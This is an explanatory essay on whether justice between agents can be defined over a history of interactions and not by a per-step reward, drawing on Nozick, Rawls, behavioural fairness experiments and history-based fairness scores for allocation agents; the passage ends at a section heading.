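# Can justice be defined over a history of interactions instead of by a reward? Formal accounts and their relation to social norms for artificial agents

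## What does it mean to call a history just, and how does that differ from a reward?

On a history-based account of justice, whether dealings between two or more parties are just depends on who did what, and in what order. Rival accounts hold that it depends only on how much each party ends up with. Philosophers have long argued over this choice, and it has recently become a technical question too, because engineers now build artificial agents that divide goods, bargain and cooperate. They usually specify what such an agent should do through a reward, a number that the agent learns to maximize. If justice depends on what has happened between the parties, a reward given at each step may not be able to express it.

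The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry takes its core definition from the *Institutes* of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law: "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". On this definition, justice concerns claims that one party can make against another, and there must be an agent who could have met them. Nobody commits an injustice when a talented person dies young of cancer, even if it feels like one. The words "constant and perpetual" mean that cases alike in the relevant respects must be treated the same way.

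### One item per round

In a simple example, a server has one doughnut to give away in each of four rounds, and two customers, A and B, both want it. The server can't split the doughnut. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) runs a larger version with five customers and a hundred rounds, but the smaller one is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The server is the agent, which makes the decisions. The state is the situation at the start of a round, and an action is what the agent then does, which here is to give the doughnut to A or to B. A history, which many papers call a trace or trajectory, is the ordered record of states and actions. The state here is always the same, with a fresh doughnut and two people waiting, so a string of letters is enough to record the history. ABAB means that A got the first and third doughnuts and B got the second and fourth.

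A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action the agent can take. It may depend on everything that has happened so far or only on the current state, and researchers call the second kind Markovian. A server who flips a coin every round needs no memory. Over four rounds, sixteen histories are equally likely, but each customer gets two doughnuts in only six of them, and in two of them one customer gets nothing. A server who gives to whoever has had fewer, and flips the coin only when the customers are level, must remember how many each has had. That policy can produce only ABAB, ABBA, BAAB and BABA, all of which split the doughnuts evenly.

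The tally could be included in the state, but the usual definition of a state doesn't always require it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, requires the state to include every aspect of the past that helps predict what will happen next and what reward will come with it. Yesterday's doughnuts have no influence on tomorrow's supply. If the reward doesn't depend on them either, the state can be complete by this definition and still omit everything B would want to complain about.

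Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and it aims to maximise the expected total, called the return. Usually the total is discounted, which means that later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ below 1 the total stays finite even if the interaction never ends, provided the rewards themselves stay within bounds. With γ at 0 the agent cares about nothing beyond the next reward.

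Customers can have returns too. Let each doughnut be worth 1 to whoever gets it and γ be 0.9. Five histories then compare as follows.

| History | Doughnuts (A, B) | Sum | Minimum | Product | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| ABAB | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.81 | 1.63 |
| AABB | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| AAAB | 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.71 | 0.73 |
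| AAAA | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.44 | 0 |

Suppose the server's own reward is 1 for each doughnut anybody receives. Its return is 3.44 in every row, so a server that learns from this reward has no reason to prefer ABBA to AAAA.

Most technical papers would call ABBA the fairest of the five, and from here on this report uses "fairness" in that sense, to mean even treatment of the parties. Justice is broader and depends on whether each party has received and done what was due. If A has paid for all four doughnuts in advance, ABBA is still fair in this sense, but it is unjust.

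### Value, reward and verdict

The sum, the minimum and the product in the table are social welfare functions, formulas that combine the well-being of several parties into one number. Alamdari and colleagues use their standard names, which are utilitarian, Rawlsian and Nash welfare respectively. An evaluator outside the process uses such a formula to measure how good an outcome is for the group. The result is the outcome's social value, and defining it does not by itself require any agent to pursue it.

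People who study groups of learning agents routinely compute numbers of this kind and keep them separate from the agents' rewards. The reason, according to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by Perolat and colleagues, is that no single number adequately tracks how a group is doing when its members have partly conflicting interests. The paper therefore introduces four measures. Efficiency is the total reward. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, and peace is the average number of steps that agents spend untagged in a game where they can tag one another.

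Sustainability depends on timing, but it is the same for both doughnut histories. Under AABB, A eats at an average time of 1.5 rounds and B at 3.5, while under ABAB the averages are 2 and 3. The group's average is 2.5 both times, even though B waits longer under AABB. Equality does not reflect this difference either, since each customer gets two doughnuts in both histories.

An evaluator's score can also be used as a reward. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) trains a reward model, a learned predictor that supplies the agents' rewards, on social measures such as efficiency multiplied by equality. When efficiency alone was the target, equality steadily fell in one of the two variants tested. With the product as the target, both variants ended up with high equality. An evaluator can apply the same formula afterwards to describe what happened, but as a reward it shapes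 what the agents do next.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between what a designer, Alice, wants a learning agent, Bob, to do and the signal that will get him to do it. The paper suggests treating reward as the signal. Alice's goal might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories, and some goals of each kind cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current step.

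The textbook chapter advises rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Reward is for communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is sensible advice for chess, but it suggests that justice may not be easy to capture with a reward, because complaints of injustice are very often about how something was done.

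A verdict on a history is a judgement of whether each party, at each point in the whole sequence of dealings, gave and got what was due, considering what had happened before. The verdict may be a yes or no, a ranking, or a score. A score computed from a whole history is not necessarily a verdict of this sort. For example, *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives each run of a simulated society a "Stability Score", which adds weighted terms for productivity and survival, subtracts a weighted term for the frequency of conflict, and never falls below zero. The score depends on the entire run, but it still measures social value, only over a longer period. Two runs with the same productivity, survival and frequency of conflict get the same score no matter who started the conflicts.

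### The same refusal twice

An example in which the customers also act shows why the past seems to matter. A has promised B the second doughnut, and B has promised in return to deal honestly with the server. In both histories below, B receives the first doughnut, A receives the second, B asks A for it, and A keeps it.

In the provoked history, B got the first doughnut by falsely telling the server that A had gone home. In the unprovoked history, B got it by winning the server's coin toss.

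The two histories match in every column of the table. In both, each customer has one doughnut, B's return is 1 and A's is 0.9, and any social welfare function of the doughnut counts gives the same value. The situation at the moment of refusal is also the same, with A holding a doughnut and B asking for it. But in the unprovoked history, A breaks a promise to someone who has kept faith, and B has a real grievance. In the provoked history, B's grievance is much weaker or perhaps absent. If that is right, the difference must come from the first round.

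The law has rules for repairing wrongs between people, and philosophers call this kind of justice corrective. Distributive justice, by contrast, concerns how goods are divided among many claimants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bill steals Alice's computer and must give it back. He must do so even if Alice was already richer than she deserved to be, and he can't take a computer from the still richer Charles instead. Even from a detailed inventory of who now has what, one could not tell that Bill is the one who owes Alice the computer.

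Some experimental evidence also suggests that people judge this way. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments in Japan with 200 participants each. In one, a restaurant worker called Bob refuses to take over a night shift for his colleague Alice, and participants rate Bob on a scale from 3 to 15. The median rating was 6 when Alice was known for covering other people's shifts, and 9, the middle of the scale, when she was known for skipping shifts for selfish reasons. The medians were also 6 and 9 in a scenario about giving a neighbour personal advice, but 8 and 9 in an anonymous giving game.

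So refusing someone with a bad record brought neither blame nor praise. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, found much the same pattern across 18 scenarios. A refusal generally lowered a person's reputation by one level, for example from good to neutral, but did not change it if the person they refused had a bad reputation.

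There is reason not to rely too heavily on these results. Alice was unreliable in general but had not cheated Bob in particular, and participants rated how reliable, likeable and sympathetic Bob was, not whether he had acted justly. They seem to have applied a social norm, a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and typically back with approval or sanction. A group can have bad norms, so *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), a simulation study, checks which norms its artificial agents arrive at and then separately measures how unequal the resulting society is and how its worst-off member fares. Still, the experiments make it hard to dismiss the doughnut pair as a philosopher's private intuition.

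The obvious reply in defense of rewards is to include the past in the current state. Adding "B lied to the server" to the state puts the two refusals in different states, so a reward can treat them differently. This works for this pair, but it is harder to say how far it works in general and whether it loses anything.

The pair shows that the verdict and the reward can differ as things stand, and work on repeated games suggests that this doesn't happen only in contrived examples. Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They criticise earlier measures of morality in this game for counting which player defected more while ignoring who defected first. Their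 four measures of justice are how rarely a player is the one to end mutual cooperation, how often the player cooperates, how much better the player treats cooperators than defectors, and how often the player returns the other's last move.

All four measures correlated negatively with the player's score, two strongly and two weakly. The result depends on the choice of opponents, which the calculation draws evenly from all strategies that respond only to the last move, including those that exploit kindness. Molnar and colleagues expect reciprocity to score higher where the surrounding population is not too hostile. Still, a negative correlation in even one population shows that these measures of justice measure something different from the score.

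### What could be just

Those four measures describe a player's long-run tendencies, not any particular game. Alamdari and colleagues define one fairness score for a history and another for a policy. This raises the question of what kind of thing the word "just" applies to, and there are four candidates.

Justice might apply to the final outcome. If only the final split matters, AABB, ABAB and ABBA are equally just, because A and B finish with two doughnuts each. The provoked and unprovoked refusals would also be as just as each other, because both end at one doughnut each. The philosopher Robert Nozick called principles of this kind end-state principles and contrasted them with historical principles.

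Justice might apply to a single history. On this view, ABBA can be better than AABB because B did not have to wait until A had finished, and the two refusals can differ because B lied in only one of the histories.

Justice might apply to a policy, understood as a probability distribution over possible histories. Suppose there is only one doughnut and one round, so one customer must go without and the history is a single letter, A or B. Both customers had the same chance if the server flipped a fair coin, but not if the server always favours A. The record "A" is the same in both cases. The Stanford entry uses a coin toss to make a similar point: neither team has a claim of justice to start the game, and if the result is just, it is only because the right procedure produced it.

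Finally, justice might apply to a set of histories compared with one another. On Monday A arrives first and the server serves A, on the principle of first come, first served. On Tuesday B arrives first and the server serves A again, because A looks hungrier. Each decision is acceptable alone, but together they suggest that the server picks whichever principle favours A. This complaint rests on the requirement to treat like cases alike, which takes at least two cases to violate, and it does not involve probabilities. The following sections test these candidates in turn, beginning with the final outcome.

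## Is a distribution just because of its shape or because of how it came about?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), written largely in answer to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), contains the best-known attack on end-state principles, which judge a distribution only by its shape at one moment. Nozick thought hardly anyone judges this way. A convict in prison has far less than most people, and we decide whether that is unjust by asking whether he committed the crime.

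Nozick also distinguished patterned from unpatterned principles. Under a patterned principle, people's shares vary with some feature of theirs, such as need, merit or hours worked. A principle of desert can be both historical and patterned. "To each according to effort" is historical because the effort lies in the past, and patterned because anyone who knows how much effort each person made can work out the shares. A server who owed customers doughnuts in proportion to the hours they had spent sweeping the shop would have to keep a running total for each customer, but wouldn't need to know how any doughnut had changed hands.

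Nozick's own view is historical and unpatterned. People hold things because they made them, bought them, inherited them, won them in bets or received them as gifts, and no single feature of a person predicts their total holdings. His entitlement theory has three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how someone can come to own what nobody owned before. The principle of transfer covers how holdings pass from one person to another, chiefly by exchange and gift. The principle of rectification covers what to do when someone has broken either of the other two, for example by theft or fraud.

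### Wilt Chamberlain's quarter of a million dollars

The argument for this view can start from any patterned principle. Suppose a society's distribution, D1, fits the chosen pattern perfectly, say with equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, the basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. Over the season a million people happily pay to watch him, and he ends up with $250,000 more than he had. The resulting distribution is D2.

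D2 no longer fits the pattern, but Nozick argued that no one can complain about it. The fans were entitled to their money under D1 and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed at home still have everything that D1 gave them. So D2 is just, and the pattern was not necessary for justice. In Nozick's phrase, "liberty upsets patterns", so a society that insists on its pattern must keep stopping people from giving money away or keep taking back what others have given them.

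In a 1975 review of the book, Thomas Nagel pointed out that the argument assumes people in D1 own their shares outright, with an unlimited right to pass them on. But a defender of equal shares need not have granted such rights. People in D1 may have held money to spend subject to tax, in which case the tax on Chamberlain's earnings takes nothing that was ever fully his.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, attacked the claim about third parties in a 1977 essay on the Chamberlain example. He argued that what my holdings are worth to me depends partly on what other people hold, because great wealth brings power over those without it. People who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born, may therefore have a complaint even though nobody touched their money. The fans may not have consented to the result either, since each agreed only to swap 25 cents for an afternoon of basketball,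 not to live alongside a new class of very rich people.

I think these replies are strong enough to block the quick inference from "everyone chose it" to "it is just". But if D2 is unjust, that is because of facts about rights, power or consent, and a defender of the pattern still has to say how much interference with ordinary giving the pattern justifies.

### One bit of memory

Nozick stated his first two principles as an inductive definition, which gives a starting case and a rule for extending it. You are entitled to a holding if you acquired it in line with the principle of acquisition, or if you got it, in line with the principle of transfer, from someone who was entitled to it. No one can become entitled to a holding in any other way. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. Nozick compared the transfer rules to rules of logic because permitted transfers preserve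 justice in the way that valid inferences preserve truth.

The definition goes over easily into the vocabulary of states and actions. Let sₜ be the situation at step t, including who holds what, let aₜ be the action someone then takes, and let P(s) be the set of actions that are permitted in situation s. Let J record whether the history so far is just:

J₀ = 1 if the starting distribution is just, and 0 otherwise

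Jₜ₊₁ = 1 if Jₜ = 1 and aₜ is in P(sₜ), and 0 otherwise

An observer who applies this rule has to remember only J, a single bit. At each step she looks at the bit, the present situation and the action, and she can forget everything else. She can't do without the bit. A may have two doughnuts because B gave him one or because he stole one, and the situation afterwards is the same. Nozick made the same point about a thief whose victims might have given him their goods as presents. They could have, but they didn't, and so he isn't entitled to them. (Computer scientists would call this rule a safety property, since a single bad step breaks it for good.)

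One bit is enough only if the permitted actions depend only on the present situation. The two refusals described earlier don't meet this condition, because whether A may keep the doughnut depends on A's promise and on B's lie to the server. Adding the promise and the lie to the state makes one bit enough again, but only because the state now records most of the history that has to be remembered.

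Cohen found a different gap in Nozick's claim that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". In his example, my rolling pin rolls out of my door and down the hill into your kitchen, where you take it in good faith for one of your own. Nobody has done anything wrong, but you have my rolling pin, so just conduct doesn't guarantee that people are entitled to what they hold. This gap is easy to close, since P can cover accidents as well as actions.

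In this scheme, the Chamberlain argument shows that permitted steps can lead out of the set of distributions that a pattern picks out. Nozick concluded that we should drop the pattern. Nagel's reply amounts to narrowing P, so that a payment to Chamberlain is permitted only with tax attached. The same inductive rule gives the verdict in both cases, so the libertarian content comes from what Nozick puts into P rather than from the form of the definition.

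### Fair steps and unfair results

Rawls also believed that some results are just only because of how they came about. He distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just result. When one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, we know independently of the procedure that equal slices are fair, and the procedure reliably produces them. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, which is to convict all the guilty and only the guilty, but it sometimes reaches the wrong verdict. Gambling has no independent standard, so if people make a series of fair bets, whatever they hold after the last one is fair. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. People must actually carry out the procedure, so nobody can justify taking your money by pointing out that you might have lost it in a fair bet.

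Rawls wanted the shares of particular people to depend on what they did under the rules and on what those rules entitled them to, so he did not judge justice by final outcomes alone. His difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group, applies to rules and institutions, not to how much each person has. Nozick could still object, correctly, that Rawls chooses the rules by looking at the pattern they tend to produce.

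In "The Basic Structure as Subject" (1977), Rawls argued that fair transactions are not enough for justice. Each agreement can be fair when people make it, yet over a long period many such agreements can produce great differences in wealth and opportunity. People then no longer meet on fair terms when they make later agreements. Rawls called the fair conditions that are lost this way background justice.

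A simple betting game shows how fair exchanges can lead to extreme inequality. Two people start with $100 each and repeatedly bet a tenth of the poorer player's money on a fair coin toss. Every bet is voluntary and neither player has an edge, but in the long run one of them almost certainly ends up with nearly all the money. Each player's expected wealth stays at $100, but the actual amounts keep changing until the stake is almost nothing, which happens only when one player is nearly broke.

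Nozick would accept this result, provided that both players knew what they were doing. Rawls would object once the loser has to ask the winner for a job. He proposed a division of labour in which individuals and firms follow fairly simple rules in their dealings, while taxes, inheritance law and public education keep correcting the inequalities that build up. This too fits the inductive rule, if the permitted steps include a tax that rises as wealth becomes concentrated. But checking each step only for fraud and force would miss the problem, because the loser can come to depend on the winner without either.

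### The first owner

An inductive definition needs a starting case, and the starting case is probably the weakest part of Nozick's theory. Every chain of gifts and sales goes back to somebody who took something that nobody owned. John Locke held that people come to own unowned land by working on it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick doubted that mixing one's labour with a thing always makes it one's own. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has foolishly wasted the juice. He kept a version of Locke's proviso, under which an appropriation is legitimate only if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed in common use.

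Cohen argued that this baseline is far too low. Suppose that A and B each gather 10 bushels a year from common land. A then fences off all of it, organises the work and hires B, after which A gets 30 bushels a year and B gets 11. B is better off than before, so the proviso is satisfied. But B might have had 30 if B had fenced the land first, and each might have had 20 if they had owned it jointly and agreed on how to work it. Cohen objects that the proviso ignores these alternatives and compares B's position only with unorganised gathering. Nozick can answer this only if the land initially belonged to nobody rather than to everyone jointly, which the two sides dispute.

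The problem also affects real property, since a great deal of the world's land was taken by conquest at some point. If J₀ is 0, no number of honest sales afterwards will change the value to 1. Nozick knew this and didn't claim that present holdings are just. Without the principle of rectification, his theory gives no way to make them just.

### Repairing a broken history

The two rules of acquisition and transfer do not cover damage. If A steals B's doughnut and eats it, nobody afterwards holds anything they are not entitled to, so on the inductive definition the distribution of what remains is just, even though B has lost a doughnut. Rectification has to address that loss, which requires knowing who took what from whom.

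Keeping track of whether a debt has been repaid takes much more than one bit of memory. Suppose A steals doughnuts from B, eats them and later pays them back one at a time, and their history counts as repaired once the repayments equal the thefts. An observer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible memory settings. The number of thefts could be anything from 0 to 2ᵐ, which is one more possibility than she has settings, so at least two different totals must leave her memory in the same setting. She then can't tell the two cases apart, and repayments that clear the smaller debt will also seem to her to clear the larger one. This argument works for every m, so no fixed number of bits is enough unless the debt has a maximum size.

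The observer could handle this simple case with a ledger of debts. Real cases are harder, because Nozick's principle requires the best estimate of what would have happened if the injustice had never taken place. Neither a ledger nor a complete record of what did happen contains that information.

Nozick conceded that because we usually don't know the details of past injustice, a society might adopt a rough rule of thumb and arrange things so that its worst-off group does as well as possible. His reason was that victims of injustice and their descendants are probably over-represented among the worst off. The rule is close to Rawls's difference principle, but Nozick offered it only as a substitute for missing history, not as a theory of justice. Even a strict historical theorist may therefore have to act on the shape of the distribution when the records are missing.

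Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, wrote *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) with the taking of Māori land in mind. He first argued that to say who would own a piece of land today if nobody had stolen it, we would have to know what generations of rightful owners would have chosen to do with it. They might have kept it, sold it or gambled it away. Waldron doubted that there is always a fact about how people would have used their freedom, and it is hard to see why a guess about such choices should bind anyone now.

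Waldron's other argument concerns changed circumstances. Two groups live on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into the other's waterhole while its own is still full, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole on the plain except the invaded one. The intruders now have a right to share it, because nobody may shut others out from the only water left. Justice now requires the sharing that used to be unjust, even though the intruders never compensated the other group. Waldron called this supersession.

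If he is right, J can return to 1 through a change in the situation alone, but only if circumstances have really changed in a way that bears on the original claim. Many indigenous peoples can reply that their land is not comparable to the only waterhole on the plain. The argument also has the uncomfortable consequence that a wrongdoer who expects circumstances to change has a reason to hold on and wait. Still, the waterhole example shows that a theory must take into account present circumstances as well as past violations.

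### The same offer with different alternatives

For a time, the leading economic models of fairness assumed that non-philosophers judge distributions by their shape. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real responders often turn down low ones.

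In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this with a model of inequity aversion. For two people, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is what i gets and xⱼ is what the other person gets. The parameter αᵢ measures how much i dislikes being behind, and βᵢ, which is no larger than αᵢ, measures how much i dislikes being ahead. Take an offer that leaves 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − 6α and rejecting gives 0, so a responder rejects the offer if α is greater than one third. Nothing in this calculation refers to what else the proposer could have done.

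Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer had only two options for dividing ten points. One was always 8/2, with 8 for the proposer. The other was 5/5 in one game, 2/8 in a second, 10/0 in a third, and 8/2 again in the fourth, so that the proposer had no real choice. Each responder played all four games and said in advance whether she would accept each possible offer. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder who rejects 8/2 in one game should reject it in all four.

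Nearly half of responders rejected the offer when the proposer could have split the points evenly, but fewer than one in ten rejected the same offer when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that another person was dividing ten Swiss francs with them, with no real money at stake. The students rated each possible division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind), given what else that person could have chosen. Some of the sets of options differed from those in the ultimatum games, but they are similar enough to compare.

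| What else could the proposer have offered? | Responders who rejected 8/2 (Falk and colleagues) | Average rating of 8/2 (Falk and Fischbacher) |
|---|---|---|
| A fairer split that did not leave the proposer behind, such as 5/5 | 44% | −60.9 |
| Only the reverse split, 2/8 | 27% | −47.7 |
| Nothing | 18% | −31.5 |
| Only offers that were no better for the responder, such as 10/0 | 9% | −9.1 |

The order is the same in both columns. Generous offers showed a similar effect. A gift of 8 francs out of 10 earned an average rating of +62.0 when the giver could have chosen any division, but only +41.1 when the giver had no choice. Falk and Fischbacher took this to mean that people look at both the outcome and the intention behind it. Outcomes alone can't explain why the numbers in a column differ, and people also minded an 8/2 split that nobody had chosen, which can't be explained by intentions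 alone.

The proposer offers 8/2 in all four games, but the games differ in the option she did not take. A record of actions alone would miss this difference, so anyone who wants to judge a history as these people did must also record what each party could have done at the time.

Sally Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995) removed the intention in another way. She asked responders for the smallest share of $10 they would accept and varied the source of the offer. The average answer was about $2.90 when the offer came from a proposer who would keep the rest, about $2.10 when a neutral third person made the division, and about $1.20 when a random device did. *Testing Theories of Fairness*, a companion experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, compared first movers who chose their action with first movers whose action was random. People rewarded and punished the chosen actions much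 more strongly, though Falk and Fischbacher note that some still responded to the random ones.

### Can an outcome theory be saved?

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, who had built another outcome-based model, suggested that people may compare an offer with the fairest division possible in the game. An offer of 8/2 falls short of that standard when the alternative is 5/5, but meets it when the alternative is 10/0. This would explain the large difference between those two games without appealing to intentions.

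Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, designed an experiment to rule this out. Ninety participants played games with a proposer, a responder and a third person who made no decisions. In one type of game, the proposer offered to divide $10 between herself and the responder, and if the responder refused, the third person received a fixed sum of $0, $5 or $10. In the other type, the proposer offered to divide $10 between the responder and the third person, and if the responder refused, the proposer received the fixed sum.

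For a given fixed sum, the responder faces the same amounts of money in both types of game, and only the recipients of the other two amounts are swapped. Someone who cares about the distribution, and not about who did what, should behave the same way in both. But responders rejected low offers more often when the money then went to the third person than when it went to the proposer. This makes sense if they didn't want to reward the person who had made them a low offer.

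But models based purely on intentions also failed. Responders were more likely to reject when the bystander would get $5 than when the bystander would get nothing, although these models predict that the bystander's payoff should not matter because the bystander has done nothing kind or unkind. Some responders also rejected offers when the proposer was going to receive nothing whatever the responder did, where these models predict no rejections because there is nobody to punish.

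The models that Bereby-Meyer and Niederle test here go back to Matthew Rabin, who published the first formal theory of this kind in 1993. Rabin's players get utility from money and from treating kind people kindly and unkind people unkindly. To measure kindness, Rabin compared what you give me with the midpoint between the most and the least you could have given me, leaving out wasteful options. He then divided the difference by the whole range. My view of your kindness also depends on what I think you expected me to do, so players' utilities depend on beliefs about beliefs, which ordinary game theory leaves out of utilities. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the idea to games in which players move one after another and revise those beliefs as they play.

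These models add a set of options and an account of what each party believed to the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The additions help, but the predictions depend on how a model uses them. When the alternative to 8/2 is 5/5, the responder could have received 5 or 2, so the midpoint is 3.5 and an offer of 2 falls short of it by 1.5. When the alternative is 2/8, the midpoint is 5 and the shortfall is 3. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger use the shortfall without dividing it by the range, so on their account people should resent 8/2 more when the alternative was 2/8. But the table shows that responders rejected 8/2 more often when the alternative was 5/5.

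Falk and Fischbacher have a better account of this case. They suggest that it isn't reasonable to blame a person for refusing to put herself at a disadvantage. Their model multiplies the gap between the two payoffs by a factor between 0 and 1 for how intentional the unkindness was. The factor is 1 when the proposer turned down 5/5. It drops to a constant, which varies from person to person, when her only alternative was 2/8, when she had no alternative and when her only alternative was 10/0. The model ranks the 5/5 game correctly but treats the other three alike. Responders rejected the offer in 27, 18 and 9 percent of cases in those three games, and no simple formula yet captures how people weigh the proposer's alternatives.

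### Earned and lucky shares

In the ultimatum game, the responder is also the victim, so judgement is mixed with anger and self-interest. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden avoided this in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020) by asking bystanders. They hired workers through an online labour market and paired them, with one worker in each pair due to receive $6 and the other nothing. About a thousand Americans and a thousand Norwegians, chosen to represent their countries, then decided whether to redistribute the money within a real pair.

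For some of these spectators, a lottery had decided which worker got the $6, while for others the more productive worker had got it. In a third version, a lottery had decided again, but moving money from one worker to the other reduced the total. One worker always started with $6 and the other with $0, so a person who judged only the shape of the distribution would have treated luck and productivity alike.

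In both countries, spectators left much more inequality in place when the better-paid worker had produced more. The cost of redistribution made little difference. Each spectator saw only one version, so the economists could not classify individuals, but they estimated how common each view was by comparing the groups. Around four in ten people in each country were meritocrats, who accept inequality if it reflects performance but not luck. Roughly three in ten Americans, but about one in seven Norwegians, left the lucky winner with everything. About a third of Norwegians and about one in seven Americans were egalitarians, who divide the money equally even when one worker has produced more.

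Together, the experiments are strong evidence that people don't judge distributions by their shape alone, but they don't show that people agree with Nozick. The largest group in the study by Almås and colleagues wanted pay to track performance, which is a principle of desert and thus a pattern. Most spectators in both countries also took money away from lottery winners who had cheated nobody. So people do care about how a distribution came about, but many of them care about a different part of that history from the part that matters in the entitlement theory.

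We also can't settle who is right by counting opinions. Otherwise, an equal division between a productive and an unproductive worker might be just in Oslo but unjust in Ohio. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter can explain the rejection rates without changing her mind. Punishing a proposer who passed over an even split may lead her to behave better next time, but punishing a roulette wheel can't have that effect. Reacting to intentions may therefore be useful even if justice concerns only what everyone ends up with. Similarly, Nozick could say that the 18 percent who rejected an 8/2 split that nobody had chosen disliked having less, and that their dislike did not make the split unjust.

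## How can the fairness of a whole history be measured and computed?

If the fairness of a distribution depends partly on how it came about, an engineer needs a formula that takes a whole history and returns a number. Alamdari and colleagues give a general method for constructing such formulas and introduce it with an example about vaccines.

A supplier has 80,000 doses for countries A and B and can ship 20,000 a month. Under the first plan, A gets every shipment in the first two months and B gets every shipment in the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Both countries finish with 40,000 doses under both plans, so an end-state principle can't distinguish the plans, but their running totals differ. After two months, A has 40,000 doses and B has none under the first plan, while each has 20,000 under the second.

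| After month | First plan (A, B) | Gap | Second plan (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000, 0 | 20,000 | 10,000, 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 40,000, 0 | 40,000 | 20,000, 20,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 40,000, 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000, 30,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 40,000, 40,000 | 0 | 40,000, 40,000 | 0 |

The monthly gaps add up to 80,000 under the first plan and 0 under the second. If early doses save lives, people in B have reason to care about that difference even though their country eventually catches up. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

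### Which moments count?

The recipe has three parts. The status function U takes the history so far and returns one number for each stakeholder, which measures how well things have gone for them. In the vaccine example these numbers are the running totals, but they could also be discounted returns or levels of envy. The filter B picks out the moments at which to assess fairness, returning 1 for those moments and 0 for all others. The extended aggregation function W_ex turns the resulting sequence of status vectors into a single score, with higher scores for fairer histories. If τₜ is the history up to step t, and the filter picks out the moments t₁ to tₖ, the fairness score of the history τ is

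F(τ) = W_ex(U(τ at t₁), U(τ at t₂), …, U(τ at tₖ))

With monthly assessment and minus the sum of the gaps as W_ex, the two vaccine plans score −80,000 and 0.

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fairness by when each is assessed. Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end, periodic fairness every p steps, and anytime fairness after every step. Bounded fairness is assessed at moments that depend on what has happened, for example after each million doses.

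Whether a history is judged fair can depend on when it is checked. Suppose the supplier sends whole monthly shipments to A, B, A and B in turn. An inspector who checks every second month always finds that the countries have received equal amounts and reports perfect fairness, while one who checks monthly finds B 20,000 doses behind after months 1 and 3. A supplier who knows the inspection dates can therefore keep B waiting between inspections.

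The result also depends on whether the formula combines people first or moments first. The simplest approach combines people first. It gives each moment a score, then adds up the scores, averages them or takes the worst one. But this loses track of who was behind. Sending the shipments in the order ABAB produces the same monthly gaps as ABBA (20,000, 0, 20,000 and 0), but B is behind both times under ABAB, while each country is behind once under ABBA.

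To keep this information, Alamdari and colleagues suggest subtracting the average status from each party's status at every moment and adding up each party's differences over time. Under ABAB, A's differences total +20,000 and B's total −20,000. Under ABBA, both totals are 0 because B's early disadvantage cancels A's later one. If the score is minus the sum of the squared totals, only ABBA is perfectly fair.

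Cancelling is reasonable only if a month of waiting is about equally bad for both countries whenever it happens. If B has its outbreak in the first month and A never has one, ABBA still gets a perfect score. A designer could deal with this by having U count infections instead of doses, but the mathematics doesn't require that choice.

### When is a finite memory enough?

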